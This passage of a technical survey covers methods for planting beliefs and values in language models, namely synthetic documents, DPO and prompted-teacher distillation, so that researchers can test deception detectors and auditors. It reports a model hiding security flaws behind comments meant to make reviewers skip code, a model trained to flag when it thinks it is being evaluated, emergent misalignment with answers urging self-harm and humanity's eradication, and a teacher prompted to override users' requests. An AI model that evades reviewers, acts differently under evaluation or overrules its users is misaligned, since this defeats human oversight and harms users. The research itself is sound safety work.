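SDF worked worst for claims that contradict basic knowledge. Wang and colleagues had already seen this when they trained a copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a false inverse cube law of gravity. The model used the false law to solve a physics problem, but when shown descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely, it chose the real one. The parent model's answers partly predicted such failures. Across the 24 facts, the probability that the parent assigned to the false option on multiple-choice questions accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most of the tests.

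Slocum and colleagues left ambiguous answers out of their scoring, so their rates describe only answers that took a side. That is reasonable for questions about baking temperatures, but a test of values should count answers such as "it depends on your budget".

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that training a model on documents doesn't show that it believes them. Researchers still have to establish whether it does, much as they would for an unaltered model, and the answer may depend on context or on a role the model is playing.

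### Beliefs near the planted one

A planted claim may also change what the model believes about other things. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports a small study of this in two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The author estimated belief in a statement from the model's activation vector $h$ as

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h), \qquad w = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}},$$

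where $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $w$ is the difference between the average activations on true and on false statements. For each planted claim, the author wrote 20 statements that it ought to make more likely. If astronomers discovered a dwarf planet in 2024, for example, schools have probably updated their science lessons. The table shows how far the estimates moved.

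| Planted claim | 3B model: the claim | 3B model: its consequences | 8B model: the claim | 8B model: its consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rules for baking cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet in 2024 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Results in mathematics depend on location | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

In the smaller model, the change spread to the consequences every time, but it also affected unrelated statements that should not have changed. Unrelated statements changed less in the larger model, but only the claim about mathematics clearly spread to its consequences. Each group had only 20 statements, so the smaller differences may be noise.

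Training on falsehoods also seemed to make models distinguish less sharply between true and false statements in general. In the larger model, the gap between the average estimates for plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations barely changed the gap. The author concludes that false content was responsible, but training on correct mathematics problems also lowered the gap, to 0.75, so part of the effect may come from any large change of subject.

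For a planted value, the equivalent test would check whether related values also changed. A copy that now cares more about hens might also care more about wild animals or the environment, which could follow naturally from the planted value. If the copy also became less honest about prices, a detector might respond to that change instead of the planted one.

### Recalling a claim without acting on it

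Researchers at Apollo trained gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models from OpenAI, on synthetic documents. The models gave the planted information when asked directly, but it often had no effect on their reasoning or actions in test tasks where it should have mattered. A standard run used about 9,600 documents of about 2,100 tokens each, or 20.5 million tokens in total, close to the total that Slocum and colleagues used.

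The remedies they tried all made the information come to mind more easily:

- They dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web text as well.
- They wrote documents closer to the test. A model that had to rework a program in the TypeScript language might not use a general statement that European regulators prefer defensive programming. It was more likely to use documents saying that regulators require error handling when someone reworks TypeScript services.
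- They put the actual test prompts at the start of the training documents. This helped most, but it made some models write like web pages and perform badly as assistants.
- They repeated a smaller set of documents. With the total number of training tokens fixed, three passes often gave the best results, at the cost of variety.

Each of these remedies has a drawback in a test model. The tag and the web text are there to keep the control rate down, so removing them makes stray mentions more likely. Writing documents close to the test may produce a narrow habit, so a tester could leave whole areas, such as leather goods or pest control, out of the documents and check whether the copy's choices change there too.

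Variety in the documents may help a model apply a planted fact more widely. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. Using more prompts made little difference when they asked the model about the fact directly, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in indirectly related tasks.

A model can also act on a planted claim that it recognises as false. Wang and colleagues planted the claim that human reviewers always skip code marked with a comment telling them to ignore it. When told to hide security flaws in the code it wrote, the model sometimes added such comments, although it almost always recognised the claim as false when comparing it with the truth. Simply putting the claim in the system prompt had the same effect. So neither the right answer in an interview nor the right action in a task is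 enough to establish what the model believes.

### One model for many claims

Ordinary SDF needs a new training run for every claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model that believes whatever fact is in its prompt. Each training example began with a fact inside a special tag, followed by a document that assumed the fact was true, and only the document counted towards the loss. After training, they put a new fact in the tag and used the model as a normal assistant.

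Documents made up about 94% of the main training mixture, which covered 1,025 facts. The rest consisted of ordinary requests, with either no fact or an irrelevant one in the tag, paired with the original model's answers. These examples taught the model to ignore the tag when it was irrelevant to the question. Some documents covered true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to associate the tag with falsehood.

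An answer counted as showing belief only if it followed the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts Qwen3-8B had never trained on, its rate of such answers rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. From 100 facts upwards, the rate rose by about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in facts. Adding documents about the same facts helped much less. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32.

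The resulting beliefs were weaker than those from ordinary SDF. When a user questioned an answer and then said that authoritative sources contradicted it, the model gave up the supplied fact more often than a model trained specifically on that fact. It also did worse on questions that assumed the real fact. Rewarding the model for using a fact without citing the prompt raised its scores on push-back, though not to the level of ordinary SDF. That reward targeted almost the same thing the researchers were measuring, so the scores may have improved partly because the model learned not to mention its source.

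They therefore also examined the activations with a *Jacobian lens*, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they make more likely. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent when the prompt supplied a false fact. In the trained model, these words were about as rare with false facts as with true ones. This is better evidence of belief than the answers alone, but it isn't proof.

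The method would be convenient for testing detectors, because a researcher could change the planted claim without changing the weights and use an empty tag as a control. It wouldn't suit a detector that looks for changes in the weights, since the weights would be the same in every condition. The evidence for the method is also weakest for facts about the model's own situation, which is the kind of fact a planted value would need. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that their model believes such facts, because it may just go along with them. In their early trials, these facts worked no better in the tag than in an ordinary system prompt.

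### A behaviour planted through documents

Donnelly and colleagues used synthetic documents to try to train Qwen3.5-27B to reveal when it thinks someone is testing it. The documents described a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Nothing in this description was about Qwen, so the model had to apply a rule about other models to itself.

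After this training, the model started to add the sign, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test and whether to add the sign. The researchers removed most of that reasoning in a second stage, using demonstrations and DPO. The table gives the share of answers with the sign after both stages.

| Type of prompt | No added system prompt | Told it is an X100 | Told it is an X100 under evaluation |
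|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 90.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Real users' conversations (WildChat) | 7.7% | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| Simulated office work with a temptation to misbehave | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The parent model used the sign in fewer than 1% of its answers on every set of prompts. When Donnelly and colleagues told the trained model that it was an X100 but not under evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on all the sets they tried, even the exam questions. The trained model's use of the sign therefore depends on more than the format of the question.

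The first two columns are relevant to the extra step that a value needs, in which the model links the documents to its own identity. On exam questions, the model mostly applied the rule without being told that it was an X100. Elsewhere, telling it this usually raised the rate, so the link was incomplete. In the simulated office work, it hardly ever used the sign, even when told it was being evaluated. The researchers attributed this failure to the format of tasks with tools, which was very different from the benchmark-style prompts used in the second stage.

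This is still limited evidence about training on documents alone. The second stage also trained the model to prefer answers with the sign in tests and without it in ordinary conversations, so the table can't show how much each stage contributed. Adding the sign also requires the model to judge whether it is being tested, but doesn't involve a trade-off, as putting hens ahead of a client's budget would.

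### How far evidence about facts carries over to values

The practical lessons about writing documents will probably also apply to documents about an assistant's values. Such a corpus also needs to be consistent and varied, and it can also crowd out other subjects. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses a similar method for behavioural profiles, combining synthetic documents about each profile with general web text.

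The measures of belief depth are harder to transfer to values. Cakes bake at 350°F regardless of what a model believes, but the claim that this assistant cares about hens becomes true if training makes the assistant act that way. A truth probe could therefore classify the claim as true in a copy that has only learned to describe itself differently. A tester would learn little from the probe about how the copy weighs hens against money.

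Robustness also means something different for a planted value than for a planted fact. A model that drops a planted fact after a few objections didn't hold it very firmly. But an assistant that buys caged eggs after its client insists may still care about the hens and accept that the decision belongs to the client. A better test would be to argue against the value itself, for example by claiming that hens don't matter, and then present a new choice in which nobody has given an order.

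Documents may instill a value more easily when it fits the parent's existing values, just as they instill a false fact more easily when it is plausible. Most assistants already show some concern for animals, so documents that strengthen this concern might work well. Documents describing the same assistant as indifferent to the truth might fail, as the inverse cube law did, because they would contradict a great deal of earlier training. This is a guess, but *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a related pattern, in which SDF steered models predictably when it added new associations and unpredictably when it had to override old ones. If the pattern holds for values, the parent's choices when the relevant values conflict should help to predict how well the training works.

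*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports training models on liberal and conservative conversations rather than synthetic documents. The resulting shift in outlook weakened as questions moved further from the training topics, but it still affected a separate task that measured gender bias. The study used synthetic documents only to teach facts, so it doesn't show whether the effects of documents about political values would spread in the same way.

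For now, SDF is well tested for planting plausible facts and promising but less certain for planting values. A researcher who uses it to train the animal-welfare copy should test that copy without a system prompt that names the assistant it is supposed to be.

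## Training on demonstrations and preferences

A model trained on documents about an assistant still has to apply the description to itself. Training on demonstrations removes that step, because the model trains on the answers it should give. In a demonstration for the animal-welfare copy, a caterer might ask where to buy eggs for 200 breakfasts, and the assistant would recommend the free-range supplier and state the extra cost.

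### One answer or two

In demonstration fine-tuning, the loss covers only the assistant's words. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it is

$$L_{\text{demo}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The caterer's question is part of $x$, so it affects the model's predictions but adds nothing to the loss. In longer conversations, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) also excludes the earlier turns from the loss, which is computed only on the final answer.

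This loss gives every token of the answer the same weight. Training therefore makes the model more likely to give the free-range recommendation, but also to copy the answer's length, its politeness and any friendly question at the end. The data doesn't mark which of these the researchers meant to teach.

DPO adds a contrast. Each example has a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt, and the loss is

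$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ is a constant the researchers choose. Each log-ratio measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. Both log-ratios start at zero, so the loss starts at $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

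Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has brought the log-ratios to $+2$ for the free-range answer and $-3$ for the caged one. The first answer is now about seven times as likely as it was, and the second about a twentieth as likely. The log-ratios differ by 5, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$, the loss is $-\log 0.62 \approx 0.47$.

Log-ratios of $-1$ and $-6$ would give the same loss, although the preferred answer would be less likely than before training. A low DPO loss therefore doesn't show that the copy recommends free-range eggs. Both answers may have become less likely while a third became more likely, and only sampling from the copy will show whether this happened.

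The constant $\beta$ sets how far apart the log-ratios must move before the loss gets small. With $\beta = 0.01$, their difference must reach 50 to bring the loss down to 0.47, so a smaller $\beta$ should produce a larger change. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) saw this in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* when they trained models for fairness and also named the value in the system prompt. Fairness appeared in 82% of answers at $\beta = 0.01$ and in 39% at $\beta = 0.9$. But Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) report the opposite in *Value Drifts*, with larger changes at larger $\beta$. Training length might explain the disagreement, because a smaller $\beta$ also shrinks the gradient from each example, and a short run could end before the model has moved far. A researcher therefore has to tune $\beta$ for each copy, along with the learning rate.

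### Where the examples come from

Public preference datasets contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, and in some of them the two answers happen to differ in the target value. To find such pairs, Liu and colleagues had a language model judge 334,610 pairs against each of their 66 values. For each value, the model gave probabilities that answer A followed it better, that answer B did, and that there was no preference. They counted a pair as relevant to a value if the first two probabilities differed by at least 0.5. A pair can be relevant to several values, so they used a matching algorithm to assign each pair to at most one. Only 49 of the 66 values had enough pairs.

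Using each pair only once keeps the datasets from sharing examples, but the values they teach can still overlap. A pair that contrasts honest feedback with flattery also teaches the model to be blunt, whichever dataset it is in.

Arora and colleagues had a model list the values in each answer and kept the pairs in which the target value appeared in only one of the two answers. If it appeared in the rejected answer, they flipped the labels so that this answer became the preferred one. For empathy, they flipped 35,352 of 66,509 pairs. Flipping yields much more data, but those answers were originally rated worse, and the copy may learn whatever made them worse.

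They also asked people to check samples of the answers. The annotators found the target value in 99% of the answers labelled as violent, but in only 38% of those labelled as empathetic. The researchers suggest that people expect empathy from an assistant and note it only when there is an unusual amount. Annotators could miss concern for animals in the same way, since most assistants already show a little.

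Another approach is to rewrite existing answers. Arora and colleagues report that Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4 make answers warmer and more empathetic, then trained several models on the results. The models became more sycophantic and made more mistakes on factual questions. Rewriting also risks passing on GPT-4's own values.

Bhatia and colleagues generated both sides of each pair by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer 9,453 prompts twice, once supporting a position and once opposing it. Swapping the labels turned the data for one stance into data for the opposite stance without changing the text. This would suit test models well, because if the two oppositely trained copies share some change, the planted stance probably didn't cause it.

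Liu and colleagues trained their supervised copies with a form of prompted-teacher distillation. For each value, they had Qwen-3.6-27B generate 100 areas of conversation, write user messages, and answer them under a system prompt to put the value above everything else, including the user's requests. A teacher prompted this way about animal welfare would order free-range eggs against the user's instructions, and the copy might learn disobedience as well as concern for animals.

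### How far the target value moves

Ordinary preference data has little effect on a model's values. Bhatia and colleagues measured the shares of a model's answers that were supportive, opposed or neutral on topics such as immigration. Supervised training settled these shares quickly. When they trained Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the neutral share on immigration rose by 38 points and reached roughly its peak within the first tenth of training. DPO on the public UltraFeedback dataset then changed each share by at most 13 points on immigration, abortion and climate change. In most public pairs, the two answers took similar stances and differed mainly in tone, style or length.

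DPO had a much larger effect with the generated pairs, which had opposite stances. It strongly amplified a stance the model already favoured, but moved the model only partway towards one it seldom took. So it should be easier to strengthen an existing value than to override one, as may also be true of synthetic documents.

Arora and colleagues used DPO to plant 15 values, then had the copies write about 212 political issues. The table gives the average percentage of answers that expressed the planted value. A base model has had only pretraining, and an instruct model is a finished assistant.

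| Parent model | Unaltered | Prompt only | DPO only | DPO and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B, base | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 18.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B, instruct | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |

DPO alone barely changed the finished assistants, which are the usual parents of test models. This is weaker evidence against DPO than it seems, because test prompts such as an essay on regulating cryptocurrency give a model little occasion to show humour or empathy. Liu and colleagues found substantial shifts with the same $\beta$ and learning rate when they trained less finished parents and tested them on conflicts that involved the target value.

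### Sixty-six values, trained one at a time

To plant a known change, researchers need to move the target value and know what else changed with it. The largest study of this is Liu and colleagues' experiment with values from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should behave.

They began with 211 statements of desired behaviour and kept those that described a single trait that could show in one exchange and had an opposite that a model would agree to act out. The last condition excluded values about extreme risks, because models refused to write the counterexamples. Removing duplicates left 66 values, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone, and being considerate towards third parties.

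The researchers started with four base models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from Qwen 3, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For the DPO arm, they first trained each model on neutral instructions, then trained a separate copy for each of 49 values on 4,000 preference pairs. For the supervised arm, they trained a separate copy of each base model for each of 66 values on 5,000 demonstrations. The two arms produced 460 test models, which they evaluated on the 11,188 conflict scenarios from ConflictScope.

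Training consistently raised the target value, by an average of 0.26 to 0.42 on the normalised shift score, but it also moved other values. In the DPO copies of Qwen-3-8B, the target value shifted by an average of 0.33 (17 points before normalising), and the other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18 (10 points). Sampling error is too small to explain the 10-point shift, because each value appears in about 340 scenarios and the standard error of a difference should therefore be under four points. Planting a single value this way probably changes dozens of values.

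Some of that movement may have little to do with the planted value. For example, preference training on almost any data could make a model more thorough, which would raise its scores on every value that benefits from thoroughness. The shift scores can't separate this effect from the planted change because they compare each copy with its parent, not with a copy trained on neutral pairs. In the supervised arm, the parent had never been trained as an assistant, so part of the shift may come from learning to answer users at all.

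Arora and colleagues found that some values rose together. For example, copies trained for creativity often expressed innovation too, those trained for justice expressed fairness, and those trained for empathy expressed understanding. These pairs are close to synonyms, so how the answers were labelled may explain part of the overlap.

It can't explain the changes in how the copies responded to harmful requests. Copies trained for honesty, empathy or legality refused these requests more often than their parents did, while copies trained for violence or deception refused less often. The copies trained for creativity were the least safe. Every planted value also made the models more validating towards users. But during these tests the researchers kept a system prompt that named the value, so the prompt may have caused much of the change. An auditor who examines a copy without the prompt might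 see a far smaller change.

### Predicting which values will move

Running thousands of scenarios on every copy takes a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues tried to predict the spread before training. They represented each value as a vector and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. Then they checked whether training on one value had more effect on the values most similar to it, using Spearman's $\rho$, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical.

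Similarity between vectors made from written descriptions of the values barely predicted how training on one value affected the others ($\rho = 0.05$). The best vectors came from the parent model's activations on answers that followed or violated each value, and reached 0.45. The highest possible score was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value can raise a second more than training on the second raises the first.

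Values that sound unrelated can therefore move together, and similar-sounding ones can move separately, so a researcher who chose which side effects to check by reading a list of definitions would miss many of them. A correlation of 0.45 is good enough to decide which values to test first, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. Computing the vectors from the actual DPO pairs gave only a small improvement, which may have been due to chance.

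The spread was more consistent across models than across methods. The full tables of shifts correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 between any two models trained with DPO, and at 0.87 to 0.94 between any two with supervised training. A DPO table and a supervised table correlated at only 0.58 to 0.69, even for the same model. The DPO and supervised arms also used different data and parent models, so the training method may not fully explain the difference. Still, side effects measured on one model may be a fair guide to another model trained the same way, and a much poorer guide to a copy made by a different method.

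Planting several values at once is another option. Liu and colleagues trained 64 copies of Qwen-3-8B on six values each. They then gave the copies conversations edited to look as if the copy had already given an answer that violated one of these values, and had the user ask for more. Copies returned to their values more often when the six values had similar activation vectors ($\rho = 0.43$). Planting a few related values might therefore produce a more robust test model than planting a single value, but the change would be less specific.

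### When narrow training leads to broad misconduct

The most extreme known case of spread is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers containing insecure code. Domingues and colleagues recount that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and called for the eradication of humanity.

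*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that it did not appear when the training data was secure code or when the insecure code was educational. The educational control is more informative because its code has the same flaws and only the stated purpose differs. One explanation is that the model learns from what an answer implies about its writer's intentions. If so, demonstrations of an assistant choosing free-range eggs might have different effects depending on whether it does so openly or without telling the client.

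Other narrow data has the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. A researcher who used this data to plant a preference for financial risk would also have made the model less honest.

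Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually grew as the loss on the narrow training data fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on the financial data but found no convincing case of a model learning the narrow behavior without the broad misalignment. They cite earlier work in which models learned the broad misalignment more easily than the narrow behavior. If planted values behave this way, training a copy for longer to raise its expression rate will also increase the side effects.

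The same team trained models on chemistry answers that people had written for a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted ones caused some. A control copy trained on good answers may therefore also have side effects.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increased broad misalignment. This complicates planting a value, because varied examples are also the obvious way to stop a copy from learning a narrow habit about eggs.

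The same paper traces the effect to a few directions in the model's activations that exist before fine-tuning. When the researchers removed these directions throughout training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. CAFT, a similar method by fellows of the MATS research programme, removes unwanted concepts during fine-tuning and cut misaligned answers tenfold without changing the data. Such methods might keep a planted change narrow, but they only help with side effects that the researchers thought to look for. They would also make the copy less like a model whose values had shifted in ordinary training.

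A single misalignment rate also doesn't show which kinds of misconduct a model engages in. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on thirteen datasets and scored eight kinds of misconduct separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test questions from the training domain. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control copies on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. Some misaligned copies had nearly the same overall rate but quite different mixtures of misconduct. The team trained each model only once per dataset, so chance differences between runs may explain part of these differences in mixture.

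### Harmless answers with a slant

Training a model to hold an ordinary value can still change its views on other topics, even though the data would contain nothing as bad as insecure code. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on right-leaning answers to 200 economics questions. The answers were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose. The trained copy moved to the right on topics that weren't in the training data, such as criminal justice and the environment. A second copy, trained on left-leaning answers to the same questions, moved to the left. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shifts were 0.19 to the right and 0.17 to the left.

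Answers to questions without political meaning, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed, except when the choice involved literal directions. Given choices such as turning left or right at a fork, the parent chose the option on the "right" side (which included clockwise and starboard) in 47% of cases, the right-trained copy in 54% and the left-trained copy in 42%. At least some of the change apparently spread through associations between words.

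A third copy, trained on balanced answers, also ended up to the right of the parent. Data that looks neutral to its writers can shift a model's values, so a control copy needs the same tests as the copy with the planted value.

Mixing in an equal amount of generic assistant data reduced the spread but didn't remove it. The left-trained copy kept about half of its shift and still differed from the parent in all ten categories outside economics, while the right-trained copy differed in two of them. The shifts were also smaller in another model, Gemma 3 12B, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

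Graham and colleagues suggest previewing the spread without training, by putting five training examples in the parent's system prompt and running the same tests. In their experiments, this usually showed the direction of the spread but not its full size. Fine-tuning sometimes moved the model on subjects where the examples in the prompt had no effect, so a preview that shows no side effects doesn't rule them out.

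Opposite training data doesn't always have opposite effects. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both copies' political answers moved well away from the parent model's, but they usually resembled each other. A researcher who had trained only the second copy could easily have attributed its shift to the teams being Southern.

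In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues identified what they call general political neurons, which affect a model's stance on many topics at once. If training on one topic changes these neurons, it would also change the model's stance on other topics.

The change spreads less to topics further from the training data. This happened in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) after training on political conversations, though that training still affected results on a separate test of gender bias. The study also trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Those models changed their sentiment on closely related questions but not their behaviour on other tasks.

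The study concludes that training on stated preferences carries over to actions more readily than training on facts. This favours training the animal-welfare copy on demonstrations rather than on documents about farm conditions. It provides little evidence about documents that describe an assistant's values, because the study didn't use any.

### Before calling the change known

Researchers can know exactly what went into the training data without knowing what changed in the model. A control copy trained on the same catering questions helps here too, because any shift it shares with the animal-welfare copy probably comes from the training or the subject rather than the planted preference.

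The tests for the target value should also cover topics outside the training data, to show where the planted change weakens or disappears. Without those tests, if a detector finds nothing in a conversation about pest control, researchers can't tell whether it missed the change or there was no change to find.

The other values need a broader test. Similarity between activation vectors can help researchers choose which values to check first, but it misses so much that they should also check a random selection. They should test honesty about prices and deference to the client regardless of similarity, because the demonstrations involve both. The test should also cover refusals of harmful requests and include open questions of the kind that revealed emergent misalignment, with each type of misconduct scored separately. If a researcher tests 65 untargeted values at the usual 5% threshold, about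 three will seem to have shifted by chance, so any apparent shift needs a second test on new scenarios.

Unmeasured side effects also make it hard to score an auditor. If the copy has become more willing to overrule its clients, an auditor who reports this would be marked as raising a false alarm, although the change is real. If this shift is larger than the shift towards animal welfare, it would be better to rewrite the demonstrations and train again than to use the copy to test whether auditors can detect concern for animals.

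## Distilling a teacher that was given the value in its prompt

A prompted model can write the demonstrations. For example, the parent model will often recommend free-range eggs when its system prompt asks for more concern for animals. Prompted-teacher distillation collects many such answers and trains a student, usually a copy of the parent, to give them without the prompt.

### The prompt, the questions and the filter

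For the animal-welfare copy, the system prompt could reuse the description of the assistant from the synthetic documents. The prompted teacher is worth testing on the value conflicts before any training, because a prompt that barely changes the teacher leaves little to distil. In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) found across ten language tasks that the more a task's written explanations helped the teacher, the more the student gained from distilling them (a correlation of 0.75).

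The questions should cover many subjects, because a student that sees only catering questions might connect the new behaviour with catering. Snell and colleagues saw a similar problem in another experiment, where they taught a model to pick one of four tasks according to a number in its prompt. When each number appeared only with its own task's inputs, the model scored 68% given the right number and 61% given the wrong one, so it had mostly learned to recognise the inputs. When they mixed the inputs across numbers, the score with the wrong number fell to 16%.

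Researchers then filter the answers, for example by dropping those that mention the system prompt. Filtering can change the strength of the value. Suppose the teacher sides with the animals in 80 of 100 conflicts. If the filter discards the other 20 as failures, the student trains only on answers that side with the animals, and it may learn a stronger value than the teacher's. To keep the value at the teacher's strength, researchers should filter answers by quality, regardless of which option they chose.

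### The objective

Let $c$ be the system prompt, $x$ a question and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far. The teacher assigns each possible next token $v$ a probability $p(v \mid c, x, y_{<t})$, and the student assigns it $q_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$. The loss at each position is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\theta) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q_\theta(v)},$$

averaged over the answer. It is zero only when the student, without the prompt, gives every token the same probability as the teacher does with it.

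Take the word that decides which supplier to recommend. The teacher gives "free-range" 0.8 and "caged" 0.2, while the student gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.3} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 0.785 - 0.251 \approx 0.53 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

Askell and colleagues introduced this loss to build a prompt of 14 invented conversations into a model's weights. Distillation trains the model to answer as if it had just read the prompt, whereas fine-tuning on a prompt such as "you care about animals" mainly makes the model more likely to write that sentence. Similarly, a model that has just read the numbers 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the same list becomes more likely to write such lists, but it doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new conversation.

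The student usually ends up somewhat weaker than its teacher. In Askell and colleagues' tests, people preferred the prompted model to the student about 53% of the time. The gap was larger when Snell and colleagues distilled whole task instructions. The student's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 9.0 to 34.7, about three quarters of the way to the teacher's 43.4. A researcher therefore has to measure the student's expression rate rather than assume that it matches the teacher's.

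### Sampled text or full probabilities

Many projects train the student only on the text the teacher wrote, as Liu and colleagues did for their supervised copies and Sheshadri and colleagues did for their transcripts. On average, this updates the student in the same direction as the KL loss, but with more noise.

The supplier example shows why. Under the KL loss, the gradient for the student's "free-range" score is $q - p = 0.3 - 0.8 = -0.5$. Training moves the score against the gradient, so the score rises. With sampled text, the teacher writes "free-range" 80% of the time, which gives a gradient of $0.3 - 1 = -0.7$. It writes "caged" the other 20% of the time, which gives a gradient of $0.3 - 0 = +0.3$ and lowers the score. The average is again $-0.5$, but it takes many samples to estimate it accurately.

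Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, add that at many positions the prompt doesn't change the teacher's predictions. Training on the teacher's full probabilities doesn't change the student at those positions, but training on a sampled word still changes it at random, which may make it forget other things. In their experiments, which taught models facts from documents, matching probabilities worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs.

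The setup used by Kujanpää and colleagues would also suit a test model. They used a single network as both teacher and student, with its LoRA adapter switched off for the teacher and on for the student. A second KL term compared the student with the unprompted parent on unrelated questions. They included this term to prevent forgetting, but it should also keep the control rate low.

Matching probabilities requires access to them, which rules out teachers that return only text. Matching also reduces how much the filter can distort the value's strength. Even if every answer that passes the filter recommends free-range eggs, the target at the deciding word is still 0.8 to 0.2.

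### Letting the student write

A student trained on the teacher's answers learns to continue the teacher's text, which may differ from what it would write itself. For example, the student might open an answer with "The cheapest option is the caged supplier" once it is in use. If the prompted teacher rarely opens that way, its answers contain few examples of what should come next.

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answer without the prompt, and the prompted teacher then gives its probabilities for each next word. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, combined this with the reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(q_\theta \,\|\, p)$, which is about 0.58 nats in the supplier example. The reverse form mainly penalises the student for using words that the teacher would rarely use, so a student that can't match its teacher exactly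 tends to concentrate on the teacher's most common answers. For a planted value, that might push an 80% tendency closer to 100%.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of system prompt, one for answering medical exam questions and one, labelled "safety", for recognising hateful text. The table gives accuracy on 500 test questions. "Teacher's text" refers to ordinary distillation on answers the teacher generated.

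| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Teacher's text | Student's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

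On-policy training did better in five of the six rows. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the smaller gaps could be chance, but the pattern is fairly consistent. Every student also scored higher than the prompted model, probably because the students had practised on similar questions. This doesn't show that a student can hold a value more strongly than its teacher, because these prompts improve performance on a task and involve no trade-off.

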